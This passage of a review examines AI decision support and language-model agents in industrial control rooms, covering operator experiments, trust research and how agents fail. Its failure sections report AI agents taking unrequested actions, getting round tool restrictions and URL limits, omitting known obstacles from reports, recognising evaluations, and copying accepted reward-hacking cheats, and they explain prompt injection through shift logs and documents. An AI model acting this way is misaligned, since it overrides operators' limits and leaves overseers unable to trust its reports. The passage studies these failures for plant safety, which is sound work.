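A team based mainly at the Polytechnic University of Turin and Technological University Dublin ran the most relevant experiment with people, which *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant. The 92 participants had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The team split them into four groups of 23, each with more support than the last.

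| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain list | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI combined a probability model of the plant, built from expert knowledge, with a reinforcement-learning controller. The probability model detected a developing fault and picked the relevant steps from the procedure. If a step needed a number, such as a flow, the controller supplied it. The screen showed the exact number only if it fell within a reasonable range according to the probability model. The participant then made the change by hand, so the AI had the third degree of authority, recommending.

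Every participant faced three faults, each in a separate run of 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. Nitrogen normally fills the space left as a pump draws methanol out. Without enough nitrogen the tank can implode, so participants had to set the flow by hand. In the medium case, the main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly and turn the pump down in the meantime.

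The hardest case was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms and that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time the repair was supposed to be complete.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 participants. It compared each group with the one before it, which isolates the effect of each added tool.

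Ranking the alarms made little difference in the two easier cases. In the hardest case, group 2 failed less often than group 1, with a p-value of 0.034 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the ranking had no effect). Moving procedures from paper to screen helped participants respond faster in the easiest case, but it did not significantly reduce failures in any case.

The AI advice made people much faster in the two easier cases. Group 4 started to act sooner than group 3, restored the pressure sooner and set off fewer alarms. In the medium case, its settings were also closer to the procedure, and its outcomes were better on a scale from a safe tank to an implosion. In the hardest case, the only significant difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly reduce the rate of outright failure in any of the three cases.

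Some of the speed gain probably comes from early detection rather than advice. Timing started at the fault for everyone, but the AI could point out the fault before the first alarm, while group 3 had to wait for the alarm or spot the trend. An early warning with no recommendation might have produced part of the same gain, but the experiment had no group to test that. The ratings of "overall performance" in the two easier cases do not add independent support, because they sort participants by recovery time.

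The paper makes nearly a hundred comparisons, so about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The AI's effects on speed are far too strong to be due to chance, but the benefit of ranked alarms in the hardest case is less certain.

### Two models, two rankings

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. The models disagree about the case that matters most.

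| Case | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Medium | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Hardest | Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Hardest | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In the easiest case, both models give every group at least a 94% chance. In the hardest case, the AI group ranks third of four in the Bayesian network but first in the logistic regression.

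Based on their Bayesian network, Amazu and colleagues suggest that paper procedures with ranked alarms may work best under heavy load, perhaps because they are simple and familiar. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. When they compared failures directly in the hardest case, they found no significant difference between paper and screen procedures (p = 0.555) or between screen procedures with and without AI (p = 0.176).

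The logistic regression is no better as evidence for the AI. It has a single coefficient for the group number, so each step from group 1 to group 4 multiplies the predicted odds by the same factor. The model therefore has trouble representing a peak at group 2, even if there was one, and the steady rise across its row is partly a product of the formula.

The AI appears to have sped up the response to faults with a known remedy, but these data are not enough to tell whether it helped or hurt in the alarm flood.

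### Did awareness fall?

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants from what is almost certainly the same experiment. The simulator and the faults match, and the two groups in the analysis have the same equipment as groups 3 and 4. Its results therefore can't count as a second, independent confirmation. (The paper gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

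Participants with AI advice were faster and reported less workload, in line with the larger analysis. They also scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. This may be because they looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures during critical alarms, as eye-tracking showed.

The paper is inconsistent about this finding. Its abstract reports increased situation awareness, but its comparison of the groups reports a decrease, and its introduction warns of over-reliance. An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), is also inconsistent. According to its results section, the group without AI performed better overall, but according to its discussion, the group with AI did. The team's *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) also reports that performance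 improved and workload fell, but that operators may lose awareness as they come to depend on the guidance.

The two awareness measures have problems of their own. One is a questionnaire called SART, which participants filled in after each run. Its standard formula is:

SART = U − (D − S)

U is how well people felt they understood the situation, D is how demanding it was, and S is how much attention they gave it, including how alert they felt and how hard they concentrated. For example, an operator without AI might score U = 15, D = 12 and S = 20, for a total of 15 − 12 + 20 = 23. An operator with AI who understands the situation equally well but finds the task easier and more relaxing might score U = 15, D = 11 and S = 16, for a total of 15 − 11 + 16 = 20. A lower SART score may therefore partly reflect a calmer operator.

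The other measure, SPAM, scores people's answers to questions asked while they work. It should be a better test, but the AI group got different questions from the other groups, and at different moments. The other groups had to say which alarm to verify first and why it had sounded, while the AI group had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do. Answers about a suggestion do not show whether someone understands the plant, and the groups' scores are hard to compare.

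The same flaw affects a more encouraging result. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who followed the AI's values more closely had higher SPAM scores. People who pay close attention to the AI's suggestions will naturally do well on questions about them.

A loss of awareness remains plausible because people shifted their attention from the procedures to the advice, but the experiment measured that shift better than it measured awareness. A better test would ask every group the same questions about the plant, such as what the tank pressure will be in two minutes, and check the answers against the simulator.

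### What carries over to language-model agents

The AI in this experiment was not a language model, and participants could not ask it why it recommended a flow or tell it about something it had missed. An agent that can answer such questions might preserve more of operators' understanding, but it might also take up more of their attention, which is scarce in an alarm flood.

The experiment also did not test automation bias in the strict sense. Abbas and colleagues assumed the AI's recommended values were optimal, so following them was correct. To measure the bias, researchers have to give some participants wrong advice and count how many notice. Such tests matter more for language models, which can produce wrong answers that sound as confident as right ones.

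The experiment could not measure skill loss either. Most participants were students who had trained on the simulator for less than an hour, so they had little skill to lose, and the runs were far too short for them to lose it. Experienced operators might have rejected more of the AI's advice or needed it less. They might also have coped better with the alarm flood in every group, leaving the AI less room to help.

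The shift in attention is probably the result that carries over best to language-model agents, because operators will look at a box that offers the next step in plain words whatever kind of program writes the text. The uneven benefit may also carry over, because an agent has good material to work with when the fault has a written procedure and much less when the control room cannot fix the problem. Only experiments with these agents can confirm either expectation.

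### Higher automation in nuclear simulators

Other experiments are more favourable to automation. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared degrees of automation on a simulated steam-generator task. Combined effectiveness was best under high automation and under "consensual operation", in which the machine and the operator have to agree on an action.

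This result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what happens after the automation fails, and good results while it is working lead a plant to rely on it. The result does count against a blanket rule that operators should do more by hand. If operation by consent performs about as well as high automation, it looks like the better choice because it keeps the operator involved in each action, though the operator may consent without really checking.

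Decision support also helped in a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, cited by Abbas and colleagues. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%, and the students reported less mental workload. Again the participants were students, and the aid was not a language model.

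Mancuso (2025) describes a general trade-off in which lower levels of automation support awareness but demand more mental effort. One of the two studies Mancuso cites for this is by Abbas and colleagues, so the trade-off has less independent support than the number of papers would suggest. Mancuso also argues that operators need clear reasons from a system to stay aware and make good decisions under pressure.

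### Trust in language models

Trust is an attitude and automation bias is a behavior, so an operator may distrust an agent and still accept its answer because three alarms need attention. Trust still affects how often operators check its answers, and ideally it matches the agent's reliability on the task at hand.

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear power. It groups them under four factors: how trustworthy the system is (21 papers), how well it performs (nine), the perceived risk (six) and the operator's skill (five). The search also covered automation in general, so much of the evidence comes from systems that do not converse.

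A meta-analysis they cite found that an AI system's performance and reliability predict how much people trust it, but so do its apparent personality, human-like qualities and reputation. This is a problem for conversational control because a chat agent appears to have more personality than a trend line. If operators like an agent because it is polite and fluent, their trust in it can rise even when it is right no more often than before.

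In the same meta-analysis, people with more task expertise and a better understanding of the AI tended to trust it more. Their trust may be justified if experts are better at seeing what a system does well, but the finding gives no reason to assume that veteran operators will be more sceptical.

The effect of risk is also mixed. In some studies, people relied on automation more when the stakes were high. In others they used it less, and in one they became more accurate but spent longer verifying its answers. That extra checking would be desirable in a control room during normal running, but operators might not have time for it during an upset.

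Yamani and colleagues also sketch a formula in which the relevant qualities of a language model are the sum of six attributes, including safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. They leave the weights for later research. A plain sum would be a poor guide for a control room, because excellent privacy could make up for bad safety advice.

None of the experiments with people described so far tested a language-model assistant. Yamani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that researchers had yet to study how the particular risks of nuclear operations relate to trust in language models. Their own experiments were under way, including one on whether colour-coding a model's answers by confidence changes how people check them. They were extending the work to compare students with laboratory employees, which should help show how far results from students apply to people who know the field.

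### Software that estimates the operator's state

If awareness and workload affect whether operators succeed, software could try to monitor both and step in. Amazu and colleagues tested part of this idea by predicting failures from the simulator's logs. Their Bayesian network was right 89.5% of the time, compared with about 72% for always predicting success.

But its best predictor was the number of alarms during the whole run. A participant who is losing control of the plant sets off more alarms, so the model was partly recognising failures already in progress. Abbas and colleagues report that a different model was 95.8% accurate in the alarm flood, and show examples in which it predicted the failure well in advance. They propose that such a system could offer to take over when it predicts that the operator will fail, and do so if the operator confirms. But this depends on a sound decision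 from someone who is probably overloaded.

Xiao and colleagues developed NuHF-Claw, a system for nuclear control rooms that uses a simulated operator. One program matches the written emergency procedure to the controls on the screen. A second uses ACT-R, a general model of human thinking, to simulate how long an operator would take and where they might get confused. A language model helps estimate the probability of human error. If the combined risk is too high, a final check restricts what the system may do by itself and requires human approval.

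Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They report that it predicted declines in the operator's state caused by the interface and held back unsafe recommendations. However, NuHF-Claw estimates workload and awareness with a cognitive model. An operator who slept badly, or who worked on the same valve last week, may differ greatly from the simulated one. The estimates need checking against measurements of real operators before a control room uses them to decide when a person needs help.

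## How conversational agents fail

A faulty answer from an agent can mislead even an alert, well-trained operator. How easily the operator notices the error depends a good deal on where it entered the exchange. Errors can enter through the operator's request, what the agent reads, what it does, what it reports back, and sometimes a handoff to another agent. Most of these errors resemble faults that control rooms already know, but they differ in ways that matter.

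| Where the error enters | Failure | Nearest older fault |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Misread goal or wrong equipment tag | Mistyped setpoint |
| What the agent reads | Outdated data or drawings | Operator working from an old drawing |
| What the agent reads | Text mistaken for an instruction | Forged work order |
| What the agent adds | Invented reading or cause | Failed sensor |
| The action | Action nobody asked for | Operator working around a restriction |
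| The report | True but incomplete account | Omission at shift handover |
| The next agent | Error passed on as fact | Mistake repeated from the shift log |
| The months between exchanges | Gradual loss of accuracy | Sensor drifting out of calibration |

### The wrong goal or the wrong tag

Every instrument, valve and controller in a plant has a tag, a short code such as TIC-204 for a temperature controller. Operators tend to say "the feed tank" instead, so the agent has to work out which tag they mean from many near matches.

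In a hypothetical example, two parallel units each have a feed tank, with temperatures controlled by TIC-204 and TIC-214. An operator asks an agent to lower "the feed tank" from 80 to 70 °C for cleaning. The agent wrongly picks TIC-214, which controls the tank in service. The DCS accepts the new value because 70 °C is within the limits for both tanks.

An operator who mistypes a setpoint knows what number they meant and has a fair chance of spotting the wrong one on the screen. When an agent picks the wrong tank for a correct setpoint, the operator has to notice one wrong digit in a tank code they did not type. The agent's other statements won't help, because it will look up the wrong tank's temperature, steam flow and cleaning history, which will all look reasonable.

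Misreading a goal can do more damage than using the wrong tag because the goal shapes the whole plan. An agent that misunderstands "back to normal" might change eight values instead of one.

It is hard to test whether an agent will misread an operator's instructions. A typing slip rarely happens the same way twice, but an agent may misread the same phrase on every shift. It may also read a phrase correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday because its output is partly random, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the agent will read the phrase correctly again.

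### Old drawings and late readings

An agent's information about the plant comes from documents and data that go out of date. Vyas and colleagues point out that the facts are scattered over drawings, interlock lists and maintenance records. A crew can change the plant in a day, and an engineer may then correct the interlock list but forget the drawing. If someone has built a knowledge graph from the drawing, it needs correcting too.

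Suppose a crew removed the bypass line around a heat exchanger and welded the ends shut, but left the bypass valve in place and the drawing unchanged. When the exchanger plugs, an agent relying on the drawing recommends sending the flow through the bypass. The valve opens on command, but nothing flows. Testing the plan in a digital twin built from the same drawing would not have revealed the problem, because the twin would still include the bypass line.

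A person could make the same mistake using the old drawing, but the drawing has a revision date in the corner. An agent's one-sentence answer will leave out that date unless engineers design it to include one. A field operator who walks past the welded ends every night also knows that the drawing is wrong.

Readings also age. CISA encourages plants to push data out of the control network to AI systems, so that those systems have no standing connection into it. This is sensible security, but it means the agent reads a copy. The error from a late copy is roughly:

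error = rate of change × age of the copy

Late data does little harm when the process is nearly steady but a lot during an upset. A ten-minute-old temperature reading from the 80 °C tank is 1 °C too high if the tank is cooling by 0.1 °C a minute, but 15 °C too high if the steam has failed and the tank is cooling by 1.5 °C a minute.

A long conversation can have the same effect without network delay. A temperature the agent looked up at the start of an upset stays in the text the language model works from, and the model may reuse it an hour later instead of looking up the current value.

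Plant owners know that their data needs work. According to Chemical Processing, Dylan Pugh, an engineering vice-president at ExxonMobil, told an industry audience that the company's OT data must be in good shape before it tries to allow more autonomous operation.

### Text that the agent takes for an order

The operator's request, the engineers' standing rules and a paragraph from a pump manual all reach a language model as text, so the model has to infer which to obey. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or data field that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

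An agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction even when nobody intends to mislead it. In a hypothetical example, an operator asks an agent to read yesterday's shift log and get the unit ready for the day. The log contains the line "raise the tank to 85 before the transfer", which refers to a transfer that finished long ago. The agent treats the line as one of its tasks and, if it has write access, heats the tank.

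Someone who wanted to harm the plant could also insert such a line into something the agent was likely to read. CISA lists prompt injection among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and warns that manipulated data can cause an AI system to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures.

An attacker who forges a work order has to convince a person, who may find the request odd and call to check, whereas an agent only has to read injected text, perhaps in an ordinary document on the business network. What happens next depends on the agent's permissions. Older software is mostly immune to this. For example, a DCS stores a description for each tag, but the controller does not act on it, so an order typed there has no effect on the valve. Network defences can limit what text reaches the agent and what the agent can reach, but they don't change how the language model interprets the text.

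### Readings and causes that do not exist

A language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next, and the most likely continuation of "The feed temperature is" is a number. If the agent's query to the historian succeeded, the model will usually copy the right number from the result. If the query failed, a number is still a likely continuation, so the model may make one up. This kind of plausible but false statement is called a hallucination.

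GPT-4o cited greenhouse data it had not retrieved, and one of Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes it never made.

A failed sensor often freezes or jumps to the end of its scale, and the DCS can mark the signal as bad. If nobody notices, the false value appears on every screen and in the historian, where a technician can find it the next day. By contrast, a temperature invented by the agent exists only in the conversation. An operator can spot the error by glancing at the trend on the neighbouring screen, which still shows the true temperature. But the agent may give the right figure when asked again, which leaves the technician with nothing to repair.

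Invented causes are harder to catch because no instrument displays a cause. Suppose the pressure in a column is rising because a vent valve is sticking, but an agent attributes this to unusually light feed. The operator cuts the feed and the pressure drops a little, as it probably would have whatever the cause. The drop seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis, but the valve is still sticking.

Brian Ashcraft of Dow told Chemical Processing that an operator who can't explain what the software is doing must turn it off. That is a good rule for conventional APC, which doesn't explain its actions, but it works less well for a language model. The model can always supply an explanation, and an operator who believes a false one may leave the software running.

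Henkel and colleagues found that hallucination and unstable output were among the most widely reported limitations of industrial agents in the 88 publications they reviewed, along with poor generalisation, scarce data and slow responses. They counted the publications that mention hallucination, which doesn't show how often agents hallucinate.

CISA and its partner agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They define safety as physical safety, so the advice would cover a decision to keep a reactor running near a limit but not the drafting of a handover note. The agencies base this advice on their judgement of risk, not on a measured failure rate. It is unusually firm for a document in which they mostly ask plant owners to weigh costs and benefits.

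### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can understand the request, have the right data and still do something nobody wanted. The best recent evidence comes from general-purpose agents on websites, not from industrial plants. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

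Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of these bypasses to persistence. When a model could not finish the task as given, it found a way around the obstacle instead of stopping. For example, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, had it return its own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run its calculations.

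Some of the other cases have close parallels in a control room. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. An agent with permissions for both a digital twin and the live plant could similarly act on the plant if the twin stopped responding. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An operator may have to confirm a setpoint change on screen, while the software connection that an agent uses may write the value immediately.

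In a hypothetical plant, an operator asks an agent to hold a crude unit's feed at 25,000 barrels a day. The command fails because someone has put the feed loop in manual while a field operator works on the valve. The agent has permission to switch loops to automatic, which it needs during start-ups, so it switches this one and tries again.

When a PID controller can't reach its setpoint, it drives its one valve fully open or fully closed and leaves it there. An agent can look for a way around the obstacle, and each permission it has gives it another way to try.

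People also work around restrictions. At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. But an experienced operator knows that if a loop is in manual, a colleague usually put it there, and will ask on the radio before changing it.

Training may be part of the cause. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. The company also tested new detection and blocking tools against the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one. Stopping known cases is a minimum requirement, and it does not show how the tools would handle new workarounds.

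Some workarounds also weaken the defence against prompt injection. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools accept, partly to block injection attacks, but several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get past the limit. A plant can't assume that an agent will respect a security restriction when it gets in the way of a task.

These cases don't show how often such failures happen in plants, or even on websites, because a list of cases doesn't include the total number of runs. Unrequested actions can also have simpler causes than persistence, as when GPT-4o-mini switched on pumps that its own plan did not need.

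### True but incomplete reports

In a hypothetical case, an operator preparing to start a column asks an agent to check its eight temperatures. The historian returns seven readings, but the query for the eighth fails. The agent answers, "The column temperatures I checked are all within limits." The answer is true but doesn't mention the missing reading, so the operator starts the column without knowing that one thermometer has failed.

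Newer models do not necessarily report obstacles more reliably. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models mentioned obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, less often than GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Its overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

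The model had run into the obstacle but did not mention it, so better plant data would not have helped. Extra instructions might help. OpenAI says they substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, but did not eliminate them. A plant could similarly tell its agent to list every step that failed, though the tests did not involve plant work.

The usual way of checking an agent's accuracy misses this failure altogether. An auditor who compares the answer about the column with the historian will find that all seven readings are right:

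accuracy = correct statements ÷ statements made = 7 ÷ 7 = 100%

coverage = items reported ÷ items requested = 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%

At VivaWild, González-Potes and colleagues measured how far the figures in the assistant's answers differed from the logs. This helps assess accuracy, but the numerical error can be low even when the answers leave out a lot of information.

Operators also leave things out at shift handover, though one who forgets to mention the dead thermometer may remember it after leaving and call. The DCS screen may be a better comparison. It shows a missing reading as a blank or a warning next to the other seven, so nobody has to decide to mention it. A summary in words loses that safeguard because whatever writes it also chooses what to include.

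### Errors passed from one agent to another

Suppliers increasingly sell agents in groups, such as the four from ControlRooms, whose work runs from detecting a problem to drafting the handover.

Imagine that the detecting agent in such a group mistakes a real loss of flow for a faulty flow meter. The second agent recommends ignoring the meter until a technician can look at it. The log records a "faulty flow meter", and the handover repeats it. By morning, four pieces of text agree, and the incoming operator may take this as strong evidence. It is one guess and three copies. (The example is invented, and ControlRooms has not reported such a case.)

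Like an error passed between agents, an alarm flood starts from one fault and spreads, but each alarm comes from its own sensor, so ten alarms contain ten measurements. An error in a shift log is more similar, since crews can copy one another's mistakes for days. Agents can copy mistakes faster and in more confident prose. CISA warns more generally that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk that one failure will set off others.

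Agents can pass on bad conduct as well as bad information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one of the tests was wrong and would fail correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

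OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a teammate's cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. One explanation is that agents could learn from the record how to pass the test by cheating, as well as whether the team tolerated it.

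Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than after. When a warning named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record carried no label, compared with 82% if the record showed the cheat as accepted. In one experiment without an accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

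The plant equivalent might be an agent that is supposed to compare a suspicious reading with a second instrument before it closes an alarm, but closes the alarm anyway when that instrument is out of service. If the log marks the job as complete, later agents that read the log have a precedent for skipping the comparison and a way to close the alarm without it.

That is an extrapolation, because Vaid tested only programming problems, planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and measured rule-breaking, not the spread of factual errors. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But the workarounds Anthropic lists were by other Claude models, so developers can't simply be ranked by how their agents behave.

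Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%) than agents that had started with an empty record (32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was only 39%. Starting a new conversation for each job might therefore be a simple way to limit how much cheating carries over, though the new agent would also lose useful history.

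### Gradual loss of accuracy

Some failures develop over months. CISA uses the term "model drift" for the loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training data did not represent, and notes that changes to the production process can cause it. When a heating coil fouls, the forecasting models, normal ranges and procedures the agent consults go out of date, although the language model itself does not change.

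In a hypothetical case, the steam valve on the 80 °C tank is normally 40% open, and a monitoring program reports any position more than 9 percentage points from normal. Deposits build up on the coil, so the valve has to open one point further each week. If the baseline stays fixed at 40%, the program reports the problem in week 10, when the valve reaches 50%.

A program that checks a valve's position against a 40% baseline works as long as 40% stays the right baseline. If the plant switches to a colder feed that needs the valve at 52%, the program will report a fault constantly. CISA warns that such false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further human error.

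The program can instead update its baseline, say to the average of the previous four weeks. It then adapts to the colder feed within a month, but it never reports the deposits on the fouling coil, because the valve is only ever 2.5 points above that average. If asked, the agent will say that the valve position is normal. Engineers have to choose between a fixed baseline, which raises false alarms, and an updating one, which can hide a slow fault, based on which slow changes they expect.

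An agent's advice can become less accurate over time, much as a thermometer drifts. Technicians can check a thermometer against a reference instrument and adjust it, but an agent's advice has no such reference. Operators can compare its forecasts with what later happened, but someone has to track the results, because the agent's writing stays just as fluent when its accuracy falls.

Accuracy can also change suddenly when a supplier replaces the language model. GPT-6.2 did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was worse at mentioning obstacles. An engineer who looked only at an overall score might approve such an upgrade without noticing that the agent's reports had become less complete.

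### Why a quiet incident record proves little

The real failures described so far come from research trials and from general agents on the web. Plant operators will reasonably ask whether agents have caused accidents in refineries or chemical works, but a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that agents are safe there.

Few agents have been in a position to cause an accident, because few published designs have reached routine use and most commercial conversational systems only give advice. If an operator damages a pump by following bad advice, the plant may well report it as operator error. The report may not mention the software at all if the operator was using a chatbot without permission.

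Failures can also stay hidden for a long time. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, Search Engine Journal reports. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found incidents that dated back to April. Unlike an AI developer, a water company may not have full transcripts or staff who know what to look for.

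An accident-free record must be long to show that an agent is safe. If a type of event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. If 100 plants each ran an agent for a year and the agents caused no accidents, the true rate could still be 3% per plant per year. At that rate, a plant that runs for 30 years has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.97³⁰) of at least one such accident. The calculation also assumes that the plants would detect and report every accident, which is in doubt.

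Tests before installation can fill only part of the gap. According to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test would look safer on a digital twin than in the plant. This matters even without bad intent, because a test that looks artificial will differ from a real night shift.

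Reports of near misses would be more informative than accident counts, because near misses should be much more common. CISA suggests that AI vendors tell plant owners when they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary software vulnerabilities. A wrong tag that an operator caught in time would qualify, and reporting it would warn every other plant with the same product.

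### Errors that agents could catch

These failures are a reason to hesitate about using agents only if people do better, and people also make mistakes. Before the Texas City explosion, an agent that compared the start-up procedure with the valve positions could have flagged the closed drain valve within minutes. A fixed rule could have done the same, but someone would have had to write it. An agent can read the existing procedure, which is an advantage in a plant with hundreds of procedures.

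Some evidence suggests that software can do this kind of checking. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected 171 of 172 cheats. At Albemarle, statistical models of plant data help staff trace variation to drifting instruments, sticking valves and scale in pipes, according to Chemical Processing. These models do not use language, so an agent would add only explanations and the chance to ask questions.

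The benefit of having an agent review setpoint changes depends on whether it has information the operator lacks. Suppose operators on a unit make 100 wrong changes a year, and the agent catches 90% of the errors its data can reveal. If half of the errors come from a faulty reading that the agent also relies on, its data can reveal only 50, and it catches 45.

The agent will also object to correct changes. If it objects to 2% of the 9,900 correct changes, it will raise 198 false objections, and fewer than one in five of its objections will be justified. Operators who learn this may start to click past the objections. Dave Strobhar recalls an operator saying that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse", and an agent's objections could have a similar effect, with careful operators treating each one as a reason to look again.

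Finally, the agent's own errors must be subtracted from the total. If it introduces 20 that nobody catches, the unit has 25 fewer errors a year, provided the operators check their own work as carefully as they used to. These numbers are invented, but a plant could measure its own. It could let the agent review changes for several months without showing its objections to the operators, then have engineers count from the logs how often it was right.

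## Protections that do not depend on the agent

Yokogawa's learned controllers run the core of the process at the Fadhili gas plant, but the plant kept its existing interlocks and safety functions. An agent may pick the wrong tank or invent a reading, but interlocks are designed to block the most dangerous commands, and the safety instrumented system is designed to shut the process down if it still goes wrong.

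The comfort is justified only if the limits cover every serious hazard the agent could create, the protection is independent and still works whatever happens to the agent, and the process needs the protection no more often than its designers assumed.

### Hazards that the limits miss

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for assessing British major-hazard sites, distinguishes normal operating limits from safe operating limits. Ordinary control keeps the process within the normal limits, and automatic shutdowns, called trips, act at the wider safe limits. The 80 °C tank might have a normal range of 75 to 85 °C and a trip at 95 °C. If an agent holds the tank at 90 °C for a week, an alarm may sound, but the trip won't act even if the heat spoils all the product.

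An agent can also damage equipment while keeping the process within its normal range. For example, raising and lowering the feed ten times a day heats and cools a heat exchanger each time, which can eventually crack it. Trips rarely protect against this kind of slow damage.

Some dangerous conditions don't show up in the measurement that the trip uses. HSE gives the example of a stirred reactor whose stirrer loses its blades. Cooling gets worse because nothing mixes the liquid, and the reaction can run away. A shaft speed sensor shows nothing wrong because the bare shaft is still turning, but a torque sensor would reveal the loss.

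HSE also says that if a control system measures out the ingredients of a batch, and the wrong quantities could cause an unintended reaction, the plant needs a sufficiently reliable safeguard outside that system. The same applies to an agent that can edit recipes. A temperature trip that closes the feed valve does nothing about the ingredients already in the vessel.

Engineers choose trips by studying what could go wrong, usually one deviation at a time. An agent that changes eight setpoints at once can produce a combination that nobody studied. CISA and its partner agencies write that adding an AI system to a control network inevitably creates new failure states, so a hazard study done before the agent was installed is out of date.

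Even a trip that works perfectly disrupts the plant. Hot equipment cools quickly, gas may go to the flare, and units downstream lose their feed. The crew then has to restart the unit, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. At a power station or waterworks, the safe state for the equipment may leave customers without power or water.

### What independence requires

Two protections are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Under the safety standard IEC 61511, faults in the ordinary control system must not compromise the safety system. HSE treats the British edition as good practice.

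How clearly a plant can demonstrate this depends on how much the two systems share. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four arrangements. The last column of the table shows what each one means when an agent can reach the control system.

| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share | Barrier between the agent and the safety logic |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing | No connection |
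| Interfaced | A simple data link | The link's restrictions |
| Integrated | A network, sometimes also an engineering workstation | Firewalls and access controls |
| Common | The logic unit itself | Access controls inside one machine |

In 2017, integrated control and safety systems were becoming more common, but few plants used a common logic unit for both. The 61508 Association warns that security risks grow with integration and that a shared engineering workstation is a particular challenge. Engineers use such a workstation to change control logic and, with the right permission, trip settings. An agent that helps them write control logic there would need only that permission to change the trip settings too.

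Systems that are not wired together can still fail together. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank overfilled and a faulty level switch stopped both the alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown from working, according to IChemE. IChemE adds that the faulty switch does not explain why the tank got so full.

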